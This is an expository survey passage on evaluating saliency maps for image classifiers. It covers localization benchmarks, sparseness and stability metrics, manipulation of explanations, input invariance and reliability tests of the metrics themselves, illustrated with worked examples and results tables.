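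If the network used the water to answer "duck", the water belongs in an explanation of that answer, even though highlighting it would be an error if the goal were to find the duck. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which compares baselines for medical images, accordingly describes overlap with a mask as an established measure of plausibility.

### Abnormalities in chest X-rays

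Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They scored the maps against these marked regions by the area under the precision-recall curve. Ranking pixels at random gives a score of about the fraction of the image that the marked region covers, so low scores are normal for small regions.

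The control was a single mask made by averaging all the marked regions in the training and validation images. It shows where a disease usually appears and uses neither the network nor the patient's scan.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (the worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask (no network used) | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (the best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
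| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over segments of the image, was the only method that clearly beat the average mask. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM were statistically indistinguishable from the mask, and the other four methods were worse. On pneumonia, the mask beat all seven of these methods.

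The researchers also scored maps from a network with random weights. For pneumonia, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients located the disease no better with the trained network than with the random one, and SmoothGrad did better with the random one. For these methods, scoring above chance on this task would not show that the map reflects anything the network learned.

XRAI had the best localization but failed the parameter randomization test on both datasets, perhaps because its segments come from the image. Guided backpropagation passed that test here, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if its maps from the trained and randomized networks were less similar to each other than its maps of two different patients.

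They conclude that doctors who want to locate a disease should use a network trained to locate it. The study supports that advice well, but it is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the classifiers, because a classifier could detect pneumothorax from something outside the outline, such as the drain used to treat it.

### Grids of images and disconnected networks

A grid of photographs avoids the need for outlines. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a 2 × 2 grid, and the map for one class should fall on the photograph of that class. The score is

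L = (sum of the map's positive values in the right cell) / (sum of its positive values in all four cells)

A perfect map scores 1. A centred blob scores 0.25 because it puts a quarter of its weight in each cell. An edge map also scores 0.25 on average, because a photograph is equally likely to land in any cell. The grid therefore removes the advantage both have in the pointing game. It also doesn't penalise a map for marking the water around a duck, because the whole photograph counts as correct.

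Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that the known answer can still be wrong. They use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% probability, so each should contain little evidence for the other classes. But a grid might contain dogs of two breeds, and the fur of one can raise the logit for the other's breed. A map that marks both dogs would then be correct but be scored as wrong.

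DiFull removes the connections between cells by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each cell its own copy of the final classifier. The logit for the top-left photograph then depends on no pixel outside that cell, so any value a map places elsewhere is unfaithful. DiFull also puts the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

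They tested eleven methods on VGG-11 and an 18-layer ResNet, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. Backward-pass methods, including guided backpropagation, were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell. Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class. The reason is easy to see with a single feature map that responds to fur and has one position per cell:

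| Quantity | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the feature map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of the top-left dog logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient × response) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × response, position by position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it loses the information that only the top-left dog counted. It scores 0.5 here, while multiplying the gradient by the activations at each position scores 1.

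Grad-CAM's failure is solid evidence, but guided backpropagation would score just as well on a network with random weights, because its signal cannot reach the other cells, so its success is not solid evidence. A program that drew the edges of one photograph and left the other three cells blank would score 1. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull does not test whether a map is right within its cell.

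On the ordinary grid, where signals can reach every cell, pixel-level maps from all the backward-pass methods did poorly. Their positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. This is expected for guided backpropagation, since its maps for different logits are nearly identical. Noise is the more likely cause of the plain gradient's poor result.

Much of the usual gap in scores between methods comes from how much of the network each one explains. Grad-CAM explains only the layers after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input at the last convolutional layer, both scored about as well as Grad-CAM.

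Blurring also helped on VGG-11. After smoothing with a filter 257 pixels wide (the grids were 448 pixels across), pixel-level integrated gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM. Blurring can improve a ROAR score too, but even a random rectangle does well on ROAR. On a grid, blurring an edge map only moves some of its weight across the borders between cells and leaves its average score at 0.25. Blurring helps integrated gradients because positive and negative values in the same area cancel before the program counts the positive ones. But smoothing did not improve gradient × input on the ResNet, or on VGG-11 with batch normalization, a kind of layer that recentres the activations. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions.

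### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, use the training data to control which features matter to a model. Their benchmark, BAM, contains 100,000 images, each made by pasting one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, at a random place in one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

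They don't claim to know how much each pixel matters, only that the object matters more to the first network than to the second. They checked this by removing each part:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. Three metrics follow, all based on a map's average value inside the object's region, after scaling the map to run from 0 to 1:

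1. The model contrast score is the object's average saliency for the object network minus its average for the scene network.
2. The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the object less saliency than the piece of scene it covers.
3. The input independence rate starts from a picture of a dog, adjusted until adding it to a scene leaves all the logits nearly unchanged. It is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's average saliency by less than 10%.

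Yang and Kim report a baseline of about 50% for the input dependence rate, using randomly chosen regions. Working out what maps made without the network would get on all three shows that the metrics are useful mainly in combination:

| Metric (higher is better) | Edge map | Centred blob | Fresh random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contrast score | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Input dependence rate | depends on the pictures | 0% | about 50% |
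| Input independence rate | low if the dog has strong edges | 100% | about 100% |

A saliency map that always shows the same blob gets a perfect input independence rate because it ignores both the image and the network. The model contrast score is the best of the three metrics for exposing maps that ignore the network, since it compares two networks on the same image.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of the methods that draw maps. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were best on the other two metrics, although the plain gradient's contrast score was low. Most other methods, in over 80% of images, gave the adjusted dog much more saliency than the scene it replaced. In the examples, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation clearly highlighted the dog.

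Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers that differed only in how many of the ten scene classes always contained a dog. The fewer classes had dogs, the more a dog should help a network recognise bamboo forest, which was one of those classes. The guided backpropagation maps barely changed across the networks, and the dog's edges were visible in all of them. This is stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than Yona and Greenfeld's paired-image task is for it, because Yona and Greenfeld judged a few examples by eye.

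Across the ten networks, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forest by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and by almost nothing when seven or more did. Yang and Kim correlate each method's scores with this drop, and Grad-CAM's scores follow it closely. But the drop changes sharply only once, between six and seven classes, so the correlation mostly tests whether a method's scores reflect that one change.

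### When the planted answer is too easy or not unique

The main objection to tests with built-in answers is that they are unlike real tasks. Few photographs contain a pasted dog that is unrelated to the label. Yang and Kim reply that their benchmark is simpler than natural images, so a method that fails on it is likely to fail on harder images too. They concede that a method that passes might still be wrong about real photographs.

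*Feature salience* (2026) warns that planted structures that stand out visually, such as artificial lesions inserted into medical scans, may inflate the scores of explanation methods. A method that marks whatever is conspicuous would find the lesion. The paper adds that real lesions often stand out too, so apparent successes in medicine could have the same cause. An edge or brightness map would reveal this problem, because it would also find the lesion. Comparing two networks on the same image, as in the model contrast score, also guards against it.

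The network may also use a planted cue in more than one way. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a network can treat a dog as evidence for bamboo, or the absence of a dog as evidence for a bedroom. A network can also be highly accurate without ignoring a cue that should be irrelevant. The scene network in BAM did slightly better without the objects, so they affected it a little, perhaps only by hiding part of the scene. Yang and Kim therefore compare average importance between networks or images and make no claims about single pixels. They also check the comparison by removing the object.

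This answer works less well for their third metric, because two effects can cancel. In the four-pixel model, the last two pixels have weights 1 and −1, so adding 1 to each leaves the logit at 2.9. Gradient × input changes from (4, −2, 1, −0.1) to (4, −2, 2, −1.1). The average positive saliency of those two pixels doubles, so the metric counts a false positive, even though the map correctly shows that the model responds to both pixels, in opposite directions. The plain gradient passes because in a linear model it is the same for every image. Some of its success on this metric may therefore come from measuring slopes instead of contributions.

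### Whether the rankings hold

A method's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another, because the tests measure different things. Grad-CAM led on BAM, but it marked the wrong dog on DiFull and did no better than an average mask on pneumothorax. The plain gradient clearly beat the centre point in the pointing game but lost to the average mask on X-rays.

Newer work also suggests that results depend on the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines heat maps for networks that detect AI-generated images. It reports a negative result against a random baseline, but notes that several methods do beat such a baseline when the network classifies photographs of objects. The paper limits its conclusion to its own task. It also criticizes detection papers for typically showing only a few maps as illustrations, so readers cannot tell an informative map from one that reflects only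 where things usually are.

Other recent benchmarks use synthetic data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images with known answers to choose among metrics that don't require them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds correct explanations for black-and-white images, time series and tables. Its scores come from research on where people look in pictures and include AUC-Borji, chosen partly to reduce centre bias.

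The choice of AUC-Borji seems doubtful. As usually defined, it measures how often a map ranks a target pixel above a pixel drawn at random from the whole image, so a centred blob still does well if targets tend to be in the middle. Shuffled AUC, a related score, removes this advantage by drawing the comparison pixels from the places where targets lie in other images.

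## Scoring a map by its sparseness or its stability

Sparseness is how few pixels hold most of a saliency map's weight, and it can be computed from the map alone. Stability is how little the map changes when the image is altered slightly. Measuring it requires the network, but only to produce maps for the altered images. Neither measurement tests whether the highlighted pixels affected the class score.

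### Two formulas for sparseness

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, rises as a few pixels take a larger share of the map. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of a map. Sort the d values from smallest to largest, v₁ to v_d, and let V be their sum. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_k / V) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

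If all the values are equal, G is 0. If only one pixel is above zero, G is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four pixels and almost exactly 1 for a photograph. (Chalasani and colleagues give 1 for any size.)

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure complexity instead, so a low score is good. They divide each absolute value by the total to get the pixel's share p_i and calculate the entropy of the shares:

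−Σ p_i ln p_i

The entropy of the pixels' shares of the total attribution is 0 for a map with a single marked pixel and ln d for a uniform map of d pixels. The efficient randomization test of Hedström and colleagues also uses entropy, but computes it from a histogram of the map's values, so a uniform map has an entropy of 0.

The table applies both formulas to the four-pixel model. In the edge map, each pixel's score is its value minus its left neighbour's, and the first pixel's score is zero.

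| Map | Absolute values | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Entropy (lower is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel only | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0, 0.9) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Gradient × input | (4, 2, 1, 0.1) | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Brightness (no model used) | (4, 2, 1, 0.1) | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Edge map (no model used) | (0, 2, 1, 0.9) | 0.39 | 1.03 |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.39 |

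The plain gradient gets the worst possible score on both measures, although it describes the model's slopes exactly. A map that marks only one pixel gets the best possible score whichever pixel that is, even pixel 4, which contributes only −0.1.

If an edge drawing of a 224 × 224-pixel photograph marks 5% of the pixels equally, its Gini index is 0.95 and its entropy is 7.8, out of a maximum of 10.8. Randomly shuffling the pixels changes neither number, because both formulas ignore position.

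Black backgrounds raise the Gini index too. If a share q of the pixels is zero and the rest have a Gini index of G′, the whole map scores q + (1 − q)G′. On MNIST, q is about 0.8, so gradient × input scores at least about 0.8 for any network. Chalasani and colleagues noticed that ordinary networks already score well on such images, so they report only the difference between two networks' scores.

### Why anyone would want a sparse map

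Bhatt and colleagues argue that people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation that involves every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want to know the reason in simple terms. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) still uses the Gini index on the same grounds. This is a good reason to prefer the sparser of two equally faithful maps, but sparseness scores cannot show that two maps are equally faithful.

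It is also unclear how well the scores measure readability. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, notes that entropy is easy to compute but may not match what people find complex. It also describes a proposal to judge complexity by visual clarity. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet beat the plain gradient on this measure, but both partly rebuild the photograph, so the clarity of their maps is weak evidence about the network's decision.

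The same review describes a measure from Nguyen and Martínez that does use the network's output. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be kept for the expected error to stay within a set tolerance. In the four-pixel model, suppose the removed pixels are set to zero and the logit must stay within 0.5 of 2.9. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, three must be kept for gradient × input and for the brightness map, and all four for the edge map. This is a form of removal test, so its result also depends on the replacement value.

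Sparseness can be informative when the saliency method stays the same and the network changes. Chalasani and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to increase the error as much as possible. In a one-layer model, if each pixel can change by up to ε, a weight is worth keeping only if its pixel's average association with the label is stronger than ε. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights of weakly informative pixels. Integrated gradients scores are proportional to the weights in such a model, so the map becomes sparser.

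The same thing happened in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. A standard penalty on large weights raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. An edge map is the same for every network, so its index would not improve in either comparison. The difference in the index between networks therefore passes the edge-map control, which the raw index fails.

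Developers can also train a network directly for the sparseness score. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds the Gini index of a network's average saliency values to the training objective. The resulting sparse maps may be correct, since the network may have learned to use fewer features. But, as with maps trained for deletion and insertion, the score is no longer independent evidence that the maps are correct.

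Optimising the map instead of the network is riskier. Bhatt and colleagues start from several maps of the same image and look for a combination with low entropy. Simply averaging the maps can raise the entropy. For example, the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two pixels. Their algorithm therefore moves between the maps and the average only while the entropy falls. It doesn't use the network during this search, so one very sharp but wrong map can dominate the result.

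### How far a map moves when the image does

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar images should have similar explanations. If Φ(x) is the map for image x, their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over images x′ close to x

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. A low value means a stable map. They search for the worst x′ with an optimiser that may draw up to 200 maps per image. They add that no single value is ideal, so the estimate is useful only for comparing methods.

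Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is

max of ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, over images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The change matters for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. The one-variable network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 1 just below x = 1 and 0 just above it. The Lipschitz ratio is 50 for two inputs 0.02 apart on either side of the jump and 500 for two inputs 0.002 apart, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Max-sensitivity near the jump is 1 however small the radius. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by sampling random neighbours, which can miss the worst one. Bhatt and colleagues also define an average over neighbours, and count only neighbours with the same prediction. Møller and colleagues still use average sensitivity, and list a good score on it among the strengths of Ra-NEM.

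Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable map is one that is the same for every image, so a centred blob gets a perfect score. In the four-pixel model, the plain gradient also scores a perfect 0, which is correct because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. Gradient × input and the brightness map tie because all the weights are 1 or −1, so both maps change exactly as much as the image does.

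Any map becomes more stable when mixed with one that is the same for every input. For example, an equal mix of integrated gradients and a fixed centred blob has half the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients alone.

Smoothing is a less obvious way to improve the score. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most

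(largest gradient of the function) / (2σ)

where σ is the size of the added noise. Doubling the noise halves the limit, so a developer can make the map as stable as they like. With enough noise, however, the map describes the network's response to static and not to the photograph.

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improves max-sensitivity without worsening infidelity, the error in the map's predictions of how the class score changes. The table gives their ImageNet results, and lower is better in every column. They multiplied each map by the difference between the image and a baseline.

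| Map | Max-sensitivity | Max-sensitivity with SmoothGrad | Infidelity | Infidelity with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Map built to minimise infidelity | 1.33 | not given | 0.04 | not given |

A map's stability score is not a reliable guide to its infidelity. Smoothing cut max-sensitivity by at least half but barely changed infidelity. The map with by far the lowest infidelity was the least stable, but on MNIST the map built to minimise infidelity was also the most stable.

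### Changing the map without changing the prediction

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that attackers can find small changes to an image that greatly alter its saliency map while the predicted label stays the same. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the attacks worked on the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and moved the highlights to features that people would not consider important. These attacks move an image along the boundary between two classes without crossing it, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack pushes it across.

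Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar case with a ResNet and a photograph of a bull mastiff. The altered photograph was mostly indistinguishable from the original, and the probability of "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the plain gradient maps for the two photographs looked very different.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) explains this by the shape of the network's output. Consider a network that outputs the larger of two pixels. For the image (1, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (0.99, 1), the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). The images with an output of 1 lie on an L-shaped line with its corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to that line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner.

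In a deep network, the images with equal output form a surface in the space of all possible images. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, and the more sharply the surface curves, the further a small step can turn the gradient. ReLUs create corners, where the curvature is infinite. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* shows that rounding off these corners limits the curvature, and therefore how much an attack can change the saliency map. In the two-pixel network, enough rounding would give both images a gradient close to (0.5, 0.5). That gradient describes the original network's behaviour around the corner better than the original gradient on either side does.

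*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* argues that the attacks don't show the saliency methods to be broken, because the network itself is fragile. The two-pixel network supports this, since both of its gradients are correct. But it would be wrong to read (1, 0) as "the network relied on pixel 1", because making pixel 1 black would lower the output only from 1 to 0.99. The slope accurately predicts the effect of tiny changes but not large ones. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if a map changes much more than the network's output does around an image, the map's infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

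Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether a map should be stable when the network is not depends on the map's purpose. An engineer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including unstable responses to background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the thing the network predicts needs only the evidence it uses consistently.

Other work confirms that the network is at least partly responsible. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained a network on MNIST images that a program had altered to disturb the plain gradient map. The maps became more stable and looked better on unaltered images. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks that resist adversarial attacks generally have more interpretable maps. However, it measures interpretability by how well the map aligns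 with the image, so a copy of the image would score very high.

Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for one-layer models, training for stable integrated gradients is equivalent to adversarial training. They penalise the integrated gradients of the training loss between the original and the altered image, rather than the change in the map. In the worst case, the absolute values of these gradients add up to the rise in the loss, which adversarial training already minimises.

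To tell whether the map or the network changed, an evaluator could run a removal test on both the original and the altered image. If blurring the dog's face lowers the class score equally in both, but only one map marks the face, the network still depends on the face and the other map does not mark it.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test stability against a change that cannot affect the network's decisions. They add a constant m to every image and compensate for it in the first layer. A unit there computes w · x + b, so changing its bias from b to b − w · m cancels the shift. The rest of the network receives the same signals as before, and the gradient with respect to the image doesn't change either. They argue that the saliency maps should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

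In the four-pixel model, let m add 5 to the last pixel, so the input (4, 2, 1, 0.1) becomes (4, 2, 1, 5.1). The last weight is −1, so the bias goes from 0 to 5 to compensate. The logit is still 4 − 2 + 1 − 5.1 + 5 = 2.9, and the plain gradient is still (1, −1, 1, −1). But gradient × input changes from (4, −2, 1, −0.1) to (4, −2, 1, −5.1), which makes the last pixel appear the most important instead of the least.

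Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a fully connected network that reached 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, while gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it smoothed did.

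One reply is that the baseline should shift too. In the shifted four-pixel model, black is (0, 0, 0, 5), and integrated gradients from that baseline again gives (4, −2, 1, −0.1). The all-zero baseline now represents a different picture, whose logit is 5. The map (4, −2, 1, −5.1) sums to −2.1, which is 2.9 − 5, so it correctly accounts for the difference in logit between the input and that picture, although the intended comparison was with black.

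Kindermans and colleagues partly accept this. Integrated gradients passed when they set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value moves with a uniform shift. It failed again when they added a checkered pattern, which shifts some pixels and not others. They also made the map for a chosen digit show a hand-drawn cat by solving for the shift that would make gradient × input equal the cat. They limited this shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Integrated gradients also showed the cat, with either a zero or a lowest-value baseline.

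Giving the baseline the same shift as the images would remove both patterns. The experiments therefore show that choosing a baseline by its numerical value instead of by what it depicts is unsafe. This matters in practice because zero stands for the average colour, not black, in many image classifiers. Kindermans and colleagues note that people would spot a cat in the map of a digit, but might miss a similar distortion in a model of sound or text.

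Passing the test is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the model. Guided backpropagation passes because its backward pass depends only on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither. A map that is always a centred blob passes for any shift. An edge drawing passes when the shift is uniform, because the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same.

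## Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers have no true saliency map to check a metric against, but they can check whether the metric gives consistent results. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of traits such as intelligence, which they cannot observe directly. They distinguish a test's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high are reliable but not valid. If their reading changed every minute, they would be neither reliable nor valid.

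### Consistency across images, methods and metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) adapted three reliability checks from psychometrics, the field that designs psychological tests. In their analogy, the network is the person being tested, each saliency method is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the metric's scores are the marks.

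1. Inter-rater reliability is high if different images put the saliency methods in the same order.
2. Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image.
3. Internal consistency is high if different metrics give similar scores to the same maps.

For inter-rater reliability, they use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much the images' rankings disagree, and D_e is how much they would disagree by chance. α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With many images, α is roughly the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. The other two tests use Spearman's rank correlation.

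The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on the dataset. The saliency methods were the plain gradient in absolute values, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. An edge detector was the control. One metric was AOPC, computed by replacing 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. The other was the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the drop in probability when only that pixel was replaced. The table gives α for each metric.

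| Metric | Mean colour as replacement | Random colours | Mean colour, without the edge detector | Random colours, without the edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an α below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability, and every value here is lower. The highest, 0.48, would result if about 85% of the images ranked the methods in one order and the other 15% in the reverse order. Part of that 0.48 comes from the edge detector, which consistently ranked low.

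A low α could come from a noisy metric or from saliency methods that really do work better on some images than others. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores differed between classes, with frogs scoring better than most on two of the three measures. The average over 10,000 images was also very precise. The low α is therefore strong evidence against using these metrics to choose a map for a single image, but weaker evidence against using them to compare averages.

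Internal consistency was low too. The single-pixel correlation and most-relevant-first AOPC correlated at no more than 0.34 for any saliency method, and at 0.00 for DeepSHAP. The most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first versions of AOPC should correlate negatively, because a good map scores high on the first and low on the second. Instead, they correlated positively for all five kinds of map, as high as 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Its maps therefore tended to do badly on one version for the same images where they did well on the other. A likely reason is that some images lose their class score easily, whichever pixels the program replaces. The same effect could inflate inter-method reliability, which was between 0.47 and 0.67 for most-relevant-first AOPC.

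Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking of the methods. When removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, gradient × input scored best if the most relevant pixels were removed first and worst if the least relevant were. With the least relevant removed first, the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored best. Edge maps give low values to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses.

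Negative values in gradient × input and DeepSHAP maps were another cause. Removing the most negative pixels first should raise the class score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order.

These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. They recommend repeating the tests for each new model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) repeats two of the tests on a different set of metrics.

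### Small and large disturbances

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics with MetaQuantus, a software package that disturbs the image or the network's weights and records how a metric's scores respond. The scores should hardly move after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should change after a disruptive one, which alters the predicted class. For images, MetaQuantus adds noise of at most 0.001 per pixel as the minor disturbance and noise between 0 and 1 as the disruptive one. For networks, it multiplies every weight by a random number from a normal distribution centred on 1, with a spread of 0.001 for the minor disturbance and 2 for the disruptive one.

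The overall score, called meta-consistency, is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

| | Minor disturbance | Disruptive disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after | average p-value | 1 − average p-value |
| Ranking | share of saliency methods that keep their rank | share of scores that get worse |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a value near 0 when the scores have shifted systematically. If they have not shifted, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.5, so a good metric will usually score well below 1 overall.

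The next table gives ImageNet results for three saliency methods, averaged over disturbances of the image and of the weights. The last two rows are controls calculated from the formula, not results from the study.

| Metric | Meta-consistency | Share of ranks kept after a minor disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 |
| Parameter randomization test | 0.697 | 0.96 |
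| Comparison with the map of a random other class | 0.604 | 0.95 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 0.91 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.93 |
| Share of the map's weight inside the object | 0.580 | 0.76 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.92 |
| Gini index | 0.636 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | 0.562 | 1.00 |
| Control: a new random number each time | about 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Control: the class probability, ignoring the map | about 0.75 or more | 1.00 |

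Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, which is computed much like Sensitivity-n, does barely better than the random-number control, and all four of its component scores are close to the control's. A plausible reason is that its score for a single image is mostly noise from the random choice of pixel sets.

The other control gives every map the same score, the probability of the originally predicted class. Minor disturbances leave the maps tied, and disruptive ones almost always lower the probability. The control would therefore beat all ten real metrics, although it contains no information about the maps. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may still be invalid, and they advise against drawing quick conclusions from the scores.

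Their comparison is more useful for finding faults in particular metrics. The metrics that look for an object were poor at detecting disruption, and under one kind of disruption the pointing game gave a worse score to only 2.6% of the disrupted maps. They suggest that when an object is large, the highest point of almost any map falls on it. This fits with the better results on a dataset with smaller objects. Ties also contribute, since a map that hits the object both before and after a disruption doesn't count as getting worse.

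Across four datasets, the randomization and stability metrics had the highest average scores, and the sparseness metrics had the lowest. Removal metrics ranked saliency methods the least consistently.

### Five maps and four winners

The deletion and insertion metrics use only the ranking of a saliency map's pixels. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) were therefore able to rescale one map so that its highlighted area ranged from broad to narrow without changing either score.

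They proposed three more metrics that use the saliency values. The deletion correlation measures how well the saliency of each removed area correlates with the drop in class score that its removal causes. The insertion correlation does the same for restored areas and the rise in class score. Their sparsity measure is the map's highest value divided by its average, after scaling the map to run from 0 to 1. They tested these metrics on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 200 bird species.

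| Metric | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.0286 | 0.0161 | 0.0207 | 0.0215 | 0.0279 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Deletion correlation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Insertion correlation | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Sparsity | 5.28 | 6.73 | 5.96 | 8.54 | 6.63 |

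Grad-CAM++ wins on deletion, Score-CAM on insertion, RISE on deletion correlation and Ablation-CAM on sparsity.

Gomez and colleagues read the near-zero insertion correlations as a sign that saliency values reflect the effect on the class score no better than random values would. But the deletion and insertion correlations also depend on the shape of the curve. The deletion test removes the pixels with the highest saliency first, and most of the drop in class score usually comes early because little probability is soon left to lose. Even a map made without the network would therefore tend to get a positive correlation. In the insertion test, the low areas under the curve suggest that the class score rises late, when pixels with low saliency are restored, which lowers the correlation.

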